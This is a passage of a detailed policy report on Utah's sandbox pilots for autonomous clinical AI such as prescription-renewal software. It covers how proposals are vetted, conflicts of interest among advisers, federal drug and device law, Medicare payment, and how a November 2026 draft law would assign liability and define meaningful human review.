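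James Sutton, a physician assistant on the Board, raised a more basic objection in June. He said the discussion had started with how to do this, when the first question was whether to do it at all. Some of his colleagues seem less doubtful. Hamilton said in May that he appreciated the integration of AI but was concerned about how the state had gone about it, and in June Grant Madsen, a public member, saw "a great framework for moving forward."

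Utah's Board also had no national model to copy. Mark Staz of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, told the meeting that the Federation had written guidance for AI that assists a clinician but none for AI that acts autonomously.

### How the Office vets a proposal now

An application now goes through the following stages, according to guidance from the Utah Office of AI Policy and the Office's FAQ:

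1. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages. It describes the product, any evidence that it works, the rule that stands in the way and an outline of the pilot.
2. If the Office is interested, the company writes an extended proposal, typically of 20 to 50 pages, on the clinical scope, the technology, the roll-out and the monitoring.
3. Office staff review it against a published rubric. They then send it to outside clinicians and to the Clinical AI Advisory Network, a group of experts from Utah and elsewhere.
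4. The Board's AI working group and any other relevant licensing boards comment.
5. The company revises its proposal, usually several times. The revisions may change who can use the product, which medicines it covers and when it must escalate.
6. The company demonstrates the product, and the Office's staff try to make it fail. They also read the customer terms, privacy policy and insurance policy.
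7. The parties negotiate and sign the contract, and the Office publishes it with confidential business information removed.

A company with a careless safety plan would probably struggle to get through this process, but the rubric has no fixed pass mark. The Office does not require a "yes" to every relevant question, and generally accepts a firm commitment to add a safeguard later. Accepting a delay is reasonable for a translated help page, but much less so for the rule that stops a refill when a patient reports bleeding.

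Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026), the outside clinicians' names stay secret unless they ask for credit. They usually give their views in a meeting, and written comments are optional. Secrecy lets a doctor criticise a company frankly, but it also prevents anyone outside the Office from telling whether a reviewer has ties to the applicant or a competitor, or whether the Office took the advice. Boyd and Steinagel told the Board that "many" of the changes the reviewers suggested for Doctronic had gone into the pilot, but the public can't see which ones were left out.

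The call also lists primary care among the fields where the Office particularly needs reviewers. This gap is important because primary care doctors handle most of the conditions on Doctronic's formulary.

The Board's main gain from its dispute with the state is the working group. Jonathan Olsen, a physician on the Board, recommended at the June meeting that members consider proposing one. State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides that matches Olsen's talk, assigns the group to review what each product would do and the evidence on its competence, oversight and monitoring. The slides also list problems that no single proposal can solve, such as the lack of a standard way to report near misses and the lack of a clear boundary between a pilot, an experiment and ordinary use.

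The Office says it now meets the group regularly, and it lists consultation with the group among the steps it took before approving Nolla and Expect Fitness. The Board therefore largely has the prior consultation it asked for in April. Flecainide was removed after board members objected, which suggests that such consultation is useful.

The group cannot block a pilot, though. It makes recommendations to the Board, which advises the Division, and the Division's director decides whether to sign.

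The Board may also be short of time. In its slides, the State of Utah asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. At 20 to 50 pages each, they would total 800 to 2,000 pages, although some were probably still short proposals. The process relies on unpaid reviewers, and Stephen Voss, another physician on the Board, asked in June what would persuade clinicians to spend time evaluating these tools.

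### The advisers' other jobs

The Office's slides list 12 members of the advisory group and describe the list as partial. Three of the 12 work for the University of Utah or Intermountain Health. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* names others, including Rachel Hess, the chief research officer of University of Utah Health. Both hospital systems can now propose pilots, so the Office could ask advisers about a proposal from their own employer.

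This is hard to avoid in a small state, where many people who understand hospital AI are employed by one of the two systems. The usual remedy is for the adviser to disclose the connection and stay out of that review. The FAQ, the application guidance and the call for reviewers don't mention such a rule. The Office may well have one, but should publish it before the first hospital proposal arrives.

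Two other members have business interests in the field. Ryan Morley is a partner at SpringTide Ventures, an investment firm, and Mark Sendak is co-founder and chief executive of Vega Health. Their job titles don't show whether either has a stake in an applicant or a competitor. A list of members' financial interests would be more useful.

Sendak's roles also overlapped. He spoke to the Board in June as one of the invited academic experts, and said the sandbox model helps provide regulatory balance. Slides that Boyd appears to have shown at the same meeting list Sendak as an adviser to the Office. Even so, a Board member could easily have taken his comment for an outsider's view of the programme.

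Still, the network includes Mello, one of the pilot's sharper public critics. Besides criticizing the contract as unclear, she warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

### What is known about the outside evaluators

In October 2026 the state added outside evaluators to this system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ and the privacy notice on its *Contact Us* page describe the evaluators' role only in general terms.

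| Question | Answer in the Office's FAQ and privacy notice |
|---|---|
| Who are they? | Technical auditing firms and academic health organisations, none of them named |
| Who chooses them? | The Office approves them |
| Who pays them? | Not stated |
| What do they check before approval? | The clinical and technical sides of new proposals |
| What do they check during a pilot? | Logs of the AI's decisions, and whether its guardrails hold up under stress tests |
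| What data do they see? | Logs without patients' identities, and application materials where needed |
| Do they publish their findings? | No commitment to publish |
| Can they stop a pilot? | They have no stated power to do so |

It is unclear who chooses the evaluators. "Approved by" the Office could mean that the Office hires an evaluator for each proposal, or that applicants pick and pay one from an approved list. In the second case, evaluators would compete for the business of the companies they judge, and a strict one might lose customers. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies have the same problem. Evaluators paid by the state would avoid it, but they would depend on an agency that wants its programme to succeed.

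Academic evaluators have a different conflict of interest. University of Utah Health would be an obvious candidate because it is nearby and has both clinicians and researchers. Nothing in the FAQ suggests that the Office has chosen it. If the Office does, the university should not evaluate its own tools, and probably not those of a company with a competing product.

The evaluators can't stop a pilot, but that matters less because the Office can end any agreement at any time. However, no rule obliges the Office to respond to a bad finding by an evaluator. Such a finding isn't among the events that, according to the FAQ, automatically return a care pathway pilot to full physician review. Adding a failed stress test to those events would be a simple change and would protect patients before anyone got hurt.

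### The check on Doctronic's data

The only outside evaluation known to have begun is of Doctronic. According to the state's slides for the Board, an independent third-party evaluation had been "initiated", and "third-party validation of reported data" was among the improvements to the pilot. The slides don't name the evaluator or describe its method. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, so there are no figures to compare with the agreement rates from May.

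Validating the data means checking that Doctronic counted correctly, for instance that physicians did agree with 91% of the recommended renewals. An auditor with the original records could do that fairly quickly. Evaluating the software, by contrast, means finding out whether its decisions were good, which an accurate agreement rate doesn't show.

A useful evaluation could start by measuring the missing baseline, which is how often two physicians agree with each other. With about 350 requests, an evaluator could estimate a rate near 91% to within 3 percentage points.

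The Office seems to want this comparison too. In its guidance, it expects each company to publish a quarterly report with the rate at which the AI and its human reviewers disagree, next to a measured rate of disagreement between humans. The report should also give the date of any move to a new phase and the results that justified it. If companies comply, outsiders can follow the pilots much better than they could follow Doctronic's first months. But the companies would still produce the figures, so the evaluators should check these reports first.

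### Which objections an evaluation can answer

The Board can learn more from stress tests than from logs about whether the software misses danger signs. Suppose one refill request in 50 contains a good reason to refuse. An evaluator would need to read about 15,000 logs to find 300 such requests, and Doctronic may not have that many logs. But with the help of a language model and a pharmacist, the evaluator could write 300 test patients like these in an afternoon or two. If the software caught all 300, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such cases.

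The weakness is in the words "like those", because invented patients may be more forthcoming than real ones, and a company that learns the test cases can improve its software on those and little else. The evaluator should therefore keep the cases secret, write new ones regularly and repeat the test whenever the company changes its software. Repeated tests would also address much of Mello's concern about scope creep.

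A log contains only what the patient said, which is the limit Smith described. Finding what patients left out requires comparing the logs with the patients' later hospital or laboratory records. This is difficult when the logs don't identify patients, unless the state arranges for a trusted third party to link the records and then remove the names.

A private audit would also fail to meet the American College of Physicians' request for peer-reviewed evidence from varied, real-world settings, including evidence on whether the software serves disadvantaged patients worse. A March analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* called for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The evaluators could meet both demands if the Office required them to publish their methods and results, with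 trade secrets removed. Otherwise, doctors would have to trust the Office's summary of the audit, roughly as they have to now.

Evaluators could measure part of what is at stake, such as how many patients stop seeing their own doctor after a year of automatic refills and whether their blood pressure is any worse. They can do little about liability, which contracts and courts determine, and they cannot settle whether a patient ought to have a doctor who thinks about each refill. Someone who believes, like the Utah Medical Association, that AI should not replace care might still object even if the results were good.

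## Federal drug and device law

Doctors have aimed most of their objections at the state, but Utah does not control everything that makes these pilots lawful. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a state agency has no power to waive it. The Office and the Division of Professional Licensing promised not to enforce certain Utah rules. They don't enforce the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main federal law on medicines and medical devices, so they can't offer relief from it. (The Associated Press summary of the refill dispute implies that Utah waived federal requirements too, which is wrong.)

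Federal health privacy law also still applies. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* points out that companies in the pilots must limit their use of patient data to the minimum necessary. The harder problems come from the Act's rules on prescriptions and medical devices.

### Whose prescription is it?

Under the Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A pharmacy that dispenses without a valid order has "misbranded" the drug, which is a federal offence for the pharmacy and for anyone who caused it. The pharmacist and the AI company could therefore both face federal enforcement, and Utah's agreement can't protect them from it.

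The Act leaves licensing to the states, so nurse practitioners can prescribe on their own in many states. A state that gave software a real licence could therefore argue that the software met the federal test. Perrone reported that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

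The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a regulated profession. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that something non-human now has a medical licence, "whether or not we want to call it that". That is a fair description of what the software may eventually do, but the federal rule depends on whether it is formally licensed. A promise not to take enforcement action is not a licence, so the order has to come from the physician.

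Every order carries a physician's name, licence and national provider number. Under prior review, this is almost certainly enough for federal law, because the physician has looked at the case and approved the drug. Whether it is enough is much less clear once the software sends orders to the pharmacy by itself.

The best argument for the companies is that doctors already authorise drugs for people they never meet. They do this through standing orders, in which a physician signs one set of instructions and other staff apply it to each patient. When naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, still required a prescription, states including Utah used standing orders to let pharmacists dispense it. The Office similarly describes AI refills as orders that a physician approves through a protocol.

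But under a standing order, a licensed professional usually checks whether the patient fits the instructions. In the later phases of a refill pilot, software makes that check, and the pharmacist sees only the result. The Act also restricts these drugs because they are unsafe without a practitioner's supervision, and a practitioner who is merely named on an order seems to provide little supervision.

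A lot probably depends on the protocol. If a physician wrote exact rules, such as "renew lisinopril unless the patient reports any of these nine things", the software is mostly carrying out the physician's decision. If a language model decides whether a vague complaint of tiredness matters, the model makes part of the decision. The argument is weakest when the physician did not write the protocol and serves only as the named prescriber, an arrangement Doctronic's contract allows. No court appears to have ruled on an arrangement like this.

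The word "refill" makes the companies' position sound easier than it is. The Act lets a pharmacy refill a prescription if the prescriber authorised refills, but a patient who needs one of these services usually has none left. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) calls Doctronic's service "renewal" because a renewal generally needs a new authorisation from a licensed prescriber.

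The rules for controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, are stricter. Under federal regulations, only an "individual practitioner" acting in the usual course of professional practice may issue a prescription for them. Utah's pilots exclude these drugs mainly for safety, but the exclusion also avoids a much clearer conflict with federal law.

### When software is a medical device

The Act's definition of a device covers products intended for diagnosing disease, or for its "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention". According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), this includes AI intended for those purposes, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually does not regulate software for scheduling, billing or general wellness. The FDA probably would not regulate a tool that only transcribes a doctor's notes.

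The FDA judges a product's purpose by how the company presents and sells it, so a disclaimer alone does not determine that purpose. August AI disclaims medical advice in its app, but a service that decides whether someone should keep taking a blood pressure drug has an obvious medical purpose.

Many low-risk devices are exempt from FDA review before sale. A moderate-risk device usually needs clearance, which requires the company to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. A product with no comparable device on the market, as may be the case for an AI that renews prescriptions, can take a separate route.

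According to Perrone, Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Their argument has some merit, because the FDA does not supervise doctors' treatment decisions and the software is doing a doctor's task. But the FDA has treated other software as a device when it takes over a doctor's task. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them.

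The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about prescriptions. To satisfy the prescription rule, the company needs the physician to be the prescriber and the software to be the physician's tool, but a tool for treating disease looks like a device. If the software itself practises medicine, it is harder to say that a licensed practitioner issued the prescription. A company could perhaps reply that the physician practises medicine through the software, but surgeons also operate through surgical robots, which are devices.

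### The exemption for software that supports clinicians

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device. To qualify as clinical decision support, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
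3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the third condition because a patient is not a health care professional and usually can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. Software that acts alone also fails it because no professional receives a recommendation before it takes effect. The pharmacist is a professional but receives a finished prescription, without the patient's answers or the reasons for renewing it.

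Retrospective review doesn't fix this, because a doctor who reads the file a week later can spot a bad decision but can't use the recommendation to make that decision. A pilot therefore leaves the federal exemption at roughly the point when Utah moves it from prior to retrospective review, although the exemption doesn't appear in the Office's published criteria for that move.

Even prior review may not be enough, because busy physicians may defer to the software, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its answer. Nolla's app also analyses photographs of the patient's face. If those count as medical images, the app would fail the first condition even if a doctor approved every prescription.

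### August AI and Expect Fitness

Both sets of rules affect August. Its position is fairly good under prior review because a physician issues each prescription, and its software could plausibly qualify for the exemption if the physician can see the patient's answers and records. Once refills skip the physician, August would need to show that an order issued under a protocol and in a physician's name counts as that physician's prescription, and it would probably be selling a device.

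August's federal position could therefore get worse if Utah decides the company has performed well and stops requiring a physician to approve every refill. August may want to ask the FDA for its view before then, while there is time to change the product.

Expect Fitness handles no drugs, so the prescription rule does not affect it. Whether its platform is a device depends on what it does for each woman. The legal definition of a device also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, but only if it is "unrelated to" diagnosing or treating a condition. The company's general workouts for new mothers probably qualify for this exclusion, but an assessment of urinary leakage followed by exercises to treat it probably does not.

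The exemption for clinician support depends on who receives the recommendation, not on how much harm a mistake could do. The riskier plans, which a therapist reviews first, could therefore qualify, while the lowest-risk plans probably couldn't once they go straight to the patient.

In practice, Expect Fitness faces less legal risk than August. The FDA has a published policy of not enforcing device rules against software that uses videos or games to motivate patients to do physical therapy exercises at home. That policy fits the exercises better than the assessment that selects them, but it suggests that the agency considers this kind of product low-risk.

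### Gerke's questions and Utah's reply

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, asked in comments to ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's product is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review before marketing if so, and whether Nolla had the FDA's permission before the pilot began. She also asked whether an AI tool can prescribe or refill an acne treatment, or whether only licensed human physicians can.

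Gerke did not say that the pilot was illegal. Nolla has said publicly that the pilot has regulatory authorisation, but has cited only Utah's approvals.

In response to such concerns, the Office says that its agreements apply only to Utah's professional practice laws and do not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical products, software and devices. It also says it coordinates with federal partners. This response is consistent with Gerke's account of the law but answers none of her questions. If the agreements leave federal law unchanged, a company that needed FDA permission before signing one still needs it afterwards.

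The Office could help by publishing whether each company considers its product a device, which exemption it relies on, and whether it has asked the FDA. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission, and a patient or pharmacist has no easy way to find out.

### What the FDA has done

The FDA has mostly moved towards lighter regulation. In January 2026 it issued guidance on clinical decision support that partly relaxed its restrictive treatment of software for clinicians, according to the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours less regulation. For example, the FDA said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A Senate health committee report also urged the agency to stay within the limits Congress set, according to the College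 of American Pathologists. The committee's request concerns tools that support clinicians, so it does little to ease regulation of software that replaces their review.

By July the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah. A spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central.

In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care and asked for comments. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reported that the agency was considering the technology's "unique risks" as well as its promise. The discussion paper suggests that the FDA wants a role, but a request for comments is not binding. The agency does not appear to have taken action against any Utah pilot since then, and Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes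 could fill the evidence gap*, described federal regulation as stalled in December.

The FDA's restraint matters because only the federal government can bring a case under the Act. A medical society can't sue Doctronic for selling an unauthorised device, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally won't review the FDA's choice not to act.

The FDA's restraint is not legal permission, and the agency could change its position under new leadership. The usual time limit for federal prosecutions and civil penalties is five years, so a company that sends out unreviewed prescriptions in 2027 could still face a case over them in 2031.

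When the FDA stays out, patients also lose a safeguard, because the agency would normally want evidence that a new type of device is safe and effective before it is sold. Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before Doctronic launched, and that the state was mostly taking the company's word. Utah's prior review partly makes up for the lack of earlier evidence by gathering it while a doctor can still stop a mistake. The review is a reasonable substitute in the first phase, but a few hundred cases per drug group may be much less than the FDA would ask for before letting the software work alone.

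### Bills in Congress

H.R. 238, a bill from Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would settle much of the prescription question. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025, and it does not appear to have advanced since. Good Morning America reported that Schweikert's similar bill of January 2023 never got out of committee.

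The bill would not cover the Utah pilots as they stand, because they have the state's permission, at least temporarily, but no known FDA approval. Its sponsor evidently thought the wording of current law needed clarifying before AI could prescribe. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

The White House has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to look for state AI rules that obstruct national policy and raised the possibility of lawsuits and pressure through federal funding. Sheppard Mullin notes that the order does not remove states' authority over prescribing. Utah is an unlikely target because its agreements loosen rules, but their safeguards and reporting terms could conflict with a future uniform federal standard.

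### Whether Medicare will pay

Federal payment may affect these products more than the FDA does. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, released a discussion draft called the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Comments closed on 1 December. The draft is not yet a bill, so Congress cannot vote on it.

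The agency that runs Medicare is moving in a similar direction. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an eight-page plan from November that would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy as evidence accumulates. The plan proposes paying for results in areas such as chronic disease management, prevention and lifestyle coaching, and working with states to test payments in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It also calls for national standards, so that developers don't face rules that differ from state to state.

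August's refills would fit under chronic disease management, and Expect Fitness might fit under prevention. Paying for results would also weaken a refill company's incentive to escalate fewer cases, because the company would earn more when patients' blood pressure came under control.

The plan's safety standard is "better than today". This favours comparing AI with ordinary practice, as Doctronic prefers, but nobody has published a figure for how good ordinary refills in Utah are. How accurate medical AI should be is also unsettled. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked at Newsweek's AI Health Summit whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said "We don't know", according to Tanner.

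The roadmap sets a direction but does not specify payment amounts. Bettelheim notes that Medicare could pay rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. If the fee for a routine renewal assumed ten minutes of a physician's time and software did the work in seconds, taxpayers would get none of the saving.

A separate House bill, the Health Tech Investment Act, would create a Medicare payment category lasting at least five years for certain AI devices used in hospital outpatient care. Iversen (2025) reports in *New bill aims to streamline Medicare reimbursement for AI-enabled medical devices* that the bill covers only devices the FDA has cleared, so August and Expect Fitness would not qualify today. Medicare generally doesn't cover a device that needs FDA clearance and lacks it. If that rule also applied to autonomous AI, a company that wanted Medicare payment would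 have to seek FDA clearance, even if the agency never took action against it.

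## The November 2026 draft law on clinical AI

The FDA's restraint leaves injured patients to rely mainly on state courts. Utah's agreements only partly settle who is responsible for harm. A draft law that the Office posted on 24 November 2026 would settle more of that question and define what counts as a human check on a medical AI.

### Who answers for harm now

Patients in the pilots can still sue under ordinary malpractice and negligence law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relies on two of its terms to make sure somebody can pay. Every prescription must name a physician of record, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself.

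Self-insurance is the weaker option. August AI has raised $12 million in total, and lifelong care after one brain injury can cost several million. The Utah Office of AI Policy asks for the applicant's insurance policy before signing, so it can at least turn down a company whose coverage looks inadequate. The office's rule against "broadly" disclaiming liability seems to allow narrower limits on liability.

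A malpractice claim requires proof that a clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonable clinician would have done. That is much harder to judge if the physician never saw the request than in the familiar case where a physician read and approved it, and Sheppard Mullin considers the malpractice rules for AI decisions unsettled. August holds no medical licence, so a patient would probably have to sue it for ordinary negligence or for selling a defective product. Expect Fitness issues no prescriptions, but every clinical agreement has to list licensed professionals responsible for what the tool does. For exercise plans, that is presumably a physical therapist.

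The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been studying liability this year. Its *Policy Work* states that the aim is to place responsibility "where the real decision was made", not on "whoever is easiest to name". In the later phases of a refill pilot, the easiest person to name is fairly clearly the physician of record. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly complained in May that clinicians carry the liability while AI companies try to avoid it.

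### Three classes of clinical AI

The Office wrote the draft, "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", with Dave Shallenberger, a member of the Utah House of Representatives. According to Nonalgorithmic, which published a detailed account on 1 December, it sorts clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides:

- An **assistive** system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
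- A **directive** system follows an approved written protocol and acts first, leaving any review by a provider until afterwards.
- An **integrated autonomous** system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or issues prescriptions "without meaningful review".

To count as meaningful, a review has to happen before the patient receives anything. A licensed provider must judge "the specific output for the specific individual" and have the power to alter or refuse it. Five practices do not count:

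1. Checking a sample of the outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the software ran or that someone filled in the form.
4. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
5. Review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly.

In each case a human is nominally involved but may be unable to stop a particular mistake. The last exclusion is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to enforce. A doctor who approves 300 refills in an hour spends 12 seconds on each, which is plainly too little. At 60 an hour, the doctor spends a minute on each, which may or may not be enough depending on the drug, the patient and what the screen shows. The draft does not appear to set a numerical limit.

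The State of Utah had pointed out in its slides for the Medical Licensing Board that no regulatory category existed for software that behaves like a supervised or semi-autonomous practitioner. These definitions fill that gap.

### Why two of the classes would need an agreement

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. This seems to be because no licensed person has made the decision by the time it takes effect, so the state wants another way to control the system. An agreement provides that control through an audit, monthly reports and the Office's power to end the arrangement at any time.

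Today a company needs an agreement only if a state rule would otherwise block its product, and a company could decide on its own lawyer's advice that none does. The draft would remove that choice for any system that acts without waiting for a clinician's approval. It would also cover some hospital software that people don't now consider autonomous. For example, if a clinic's system renews prescriptions overnight unless a doctor objects by morning, a doctor is nominally in charge, but the clinic would still need an agreement with the state under the fourth exclusion.

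Tests under these agreements can last at most three years, so the draft offers no permanent legal basis for autonomous software, however well it performs. After that, the company would have to return to having a clinician approve each decision or persuade the Legislature to change the law again. Three years may be enough to gather evidence, but it is a short time for a business to plan around, even if Medicare starts paying for such systems.

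The sandbox may also expire, since the Utah Legislature's file for H.B. 320 gives the sandbox sections an end date of 1 July 2027. If lawmakers passed the draft without extending those sections, directive and autonomous systems would need a kind of agreement that no longer existed. An extension seems likely because the current pilots also depend on the sandbox, but it should be in the same bill.

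### Where August AI and Expect Fitness would fall

| Product and stage | Who checks, and when | Meaningful review? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| August AI, first phase | A physician checks every refill before it goes to the pharmacist | Yes, given enough time and information | Assistive |
| August AI, second phase | The refill goes straight to the pharmacist, and any clinician's check comes later | No | Directive or integrated autonomous |
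| August AI, last stage | A clinician spot-checks 5% of refills in each class of medicine | No | Integrated autonomous, at least for the other 95% |
| Expect Fitness, first stage | A clinician checks every plan before the patient sees it | Yes, given enough time and information | Assistive |
| Expect Fitness, later stages, higher-risk patients | A therapist fully reviews every plan | Yes, if the review comes first | Assistive |
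| Expect Fitness, later stages, lowest-risk patients | A clinician spot-checks plans | No | Directive or integrated autonomous |

August's spot checks do not meet the draft's test for meaningful review, because they cover only a sample of refills and happen after the refills have gone out. If August reviewed every refill the next day, it could learn a great deal about its software and might call some patients in time, but the refills would still have gone out on the software's decision alone. The Office's staged review therefore moves each successful pilot out of what the Office's draft calls meaningful review. This is consistent with the draft, which permits it under an agreement, but it makes the later stages harder to describe to patients as human oversight.

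The line between the directive and integrated autonomous classes is unclear for these products. A refill system that follows a written protocol and sends the order before anyone reads it is directive, but it is also integrated autonomous because it prescribes without meaningful review. Perhaps the difference is whether a provider eventually reviews each case. The distinction matters little, since both classes need an agreement and seem to carry the same liability.

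August could argue that the pharmacist supplies the missing review, since a pharmacist is licensed, handles one patient's prescription at a time, and can send it back before the patient gets the drug. But the pharmacist sees neither the chat nor the software's reasons, and so seems to have too little information for that review. A patient's lawyer might raise the same objection about the first phase if August's physicians see only what a chatbot gathered. The pilot would still be lawful under its existing agreement, but the dispute could decide whether the company is liable as a provider.

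Expect Fitness's single platform would fall into two classes at once, and the software would assign each woman to one of them based on its own risk assessment. If it wrongly rated a woman as low-risk, she would not get the therapist's review, but she would have a stronger claim against the company.

### What hospitals would have to write down

A hospital would have to record each AI tool's version and class, the patients it is used on, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about a failure, and who is legally responsible. The hospital could not require anyone to use a tool as a condition of employment, payment or coverage. The state would enforce these duties through the facility's licence, so they would bind University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health but probably not August or Expect Fitness, which run apps.

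A careful hospital should already know most of the six answers. The one it is most likely to lack is the software version, because vendors update often. The version matters most after an injury, when someone has to establish what the tool would have recommended that day. Before using a predictive tool, hospitals would also have to obtain information on how it was built and how well it performs. That may become harder from 28 December, when a federal rule stops requiring certified record systems to disclose this information.

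### Who would pay under the draft

Under the draft, a clinician would not be negligent merely for using AI or for declining to use it. When a clinician relies on a mistaken AI output, the law would presume that they met the standard of care, unless something the system showed them could reasonably have exposed the mistake. The patient could defeat the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have noticed the mistake. Hospitals and developers would get no such protection, including for how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

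This could encourage worse designs, because a user who is shown less can detect fewer errors and is therefore safer from a lawsuit. The definition of meaningful review partly prevents this. A clinician who sees too little to judge an output has not meaningfully reviewed it, so the tool no longer counts as assistive.

For systems that act before a clinician's review, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom a patient can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone else with the authority or "practical ability" to set up, run, restrict or switch off the system. A patient can collect all of the damages from a single controller. This is a large change from Utah's normal rule, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault.

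The definition of control is very wide. Nonalgorithmic points out that it could include a hospital that configures a system. Read literally, it might also include a cloud company that can switch off the servers. It could well include a physician who writes the protocol the AI follows, while a physician who only lends a name and licence might fall outside it because they control nothing. That would penalise the doctor who takes the job more seriously, and the Legislature should fix it before passing the bill. However, a doctor who never saw a refill would probably not get the clinician's presumption, because it covers someone who *acts* on an AI output.

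Being treated as a provider may also benefit a company. Utah's malpractice law caps damages for pain and suffering and bars most claims after four years. If controllers count as providers for the whole of that law, those limits would presumably apply to them, as would the liability. They would not get a licence, so the doubt under federal law about who issued the prescription would remain.

The draft would also bar regulatory mitigation agreements from waiving malpractice liability. No current agreement waives it, so the immediate effect would be small, but a future Office could not grant such a waiver. The ban applies only to agreements with the state, so the Office would still need its contractual rule against broad disclaimers in companies' terms of service.

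### One harmful refill under both sets of rules

Suppose a man takes lisinopril for his blood pressure, and a hospital doctor has just started him on spironolactone. Together the two drugs can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level, so doctors who combine them order blood tests. The man asks August, which is in its second phase, for a lisinopril refill and mentions "a new water pill". The software does not escalate the request, and the pharmacist, who did not dispense the spironolactone, fills the order. Two weeks later the man is in intensive care with an abnormal heart rhythm. His losses come to $400,000.

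Under the present terms, the Division cannot penalise August if the software followed its protocol. August loses that protection if the protocol required the software to escalate any new drug. The man can sue the physician of record, who will answer that they never saw the request, and he must then persuade a jury that not seeing it was negligent. He can also sue August, though the parties may dispute which kind of claim fits software. If the jury puts 70% of the fault on August and 30% on the physician, August owes $280,000 and the physician $120,000. If August's insurance stops at $200,000 and the company has no other money, the man cannot collect the remaining $80,000.

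Under the draft, August is a controller, and the man can sue it as he would sue a doctor. He still has to prove that the refill fell below the standard of care and caused the injury. If the physician wrote the protocol and could have changed it, the physician is probably also a controller, from whom the man can collect the missing $80,000. If August is the only controller, the rule on full recovery gives him a larger claim, but August can't pay it. The insurance requirement therefore matters at least as much as the new rule.

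If the refill instead happened in the first phase and a physician approved it after reading the chat, August's system is assistive and the company is not treated as a provider. The presumption is unlikely to hold, because the chat included the words "a new water pill" and a reasonable doctor would probably have asked which one.

But if the man had forgotten to mention the pill and no record showed it, the presumption would protect the physician. He could then sue only August, under ordinary law, and that can be difficult. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left the final medical decision to doctors. With a Utah presumption protecting the doctor and a contract like that protecting the developer, a patient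 might be unable to recover damages from either. This is the largest gap in the draft, and it affects assistive systems, which are by far the most common kind.

### How juries treat a doctor who disagrees with AI

Under the draft, juries would decide what a reasonable provider would have caught. The best-known evidence on how they might decide comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that they recruited 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89 to judge a written malpractice case.

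In the version that 652 of them read, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same for everyone, but the role of the AI varied:

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

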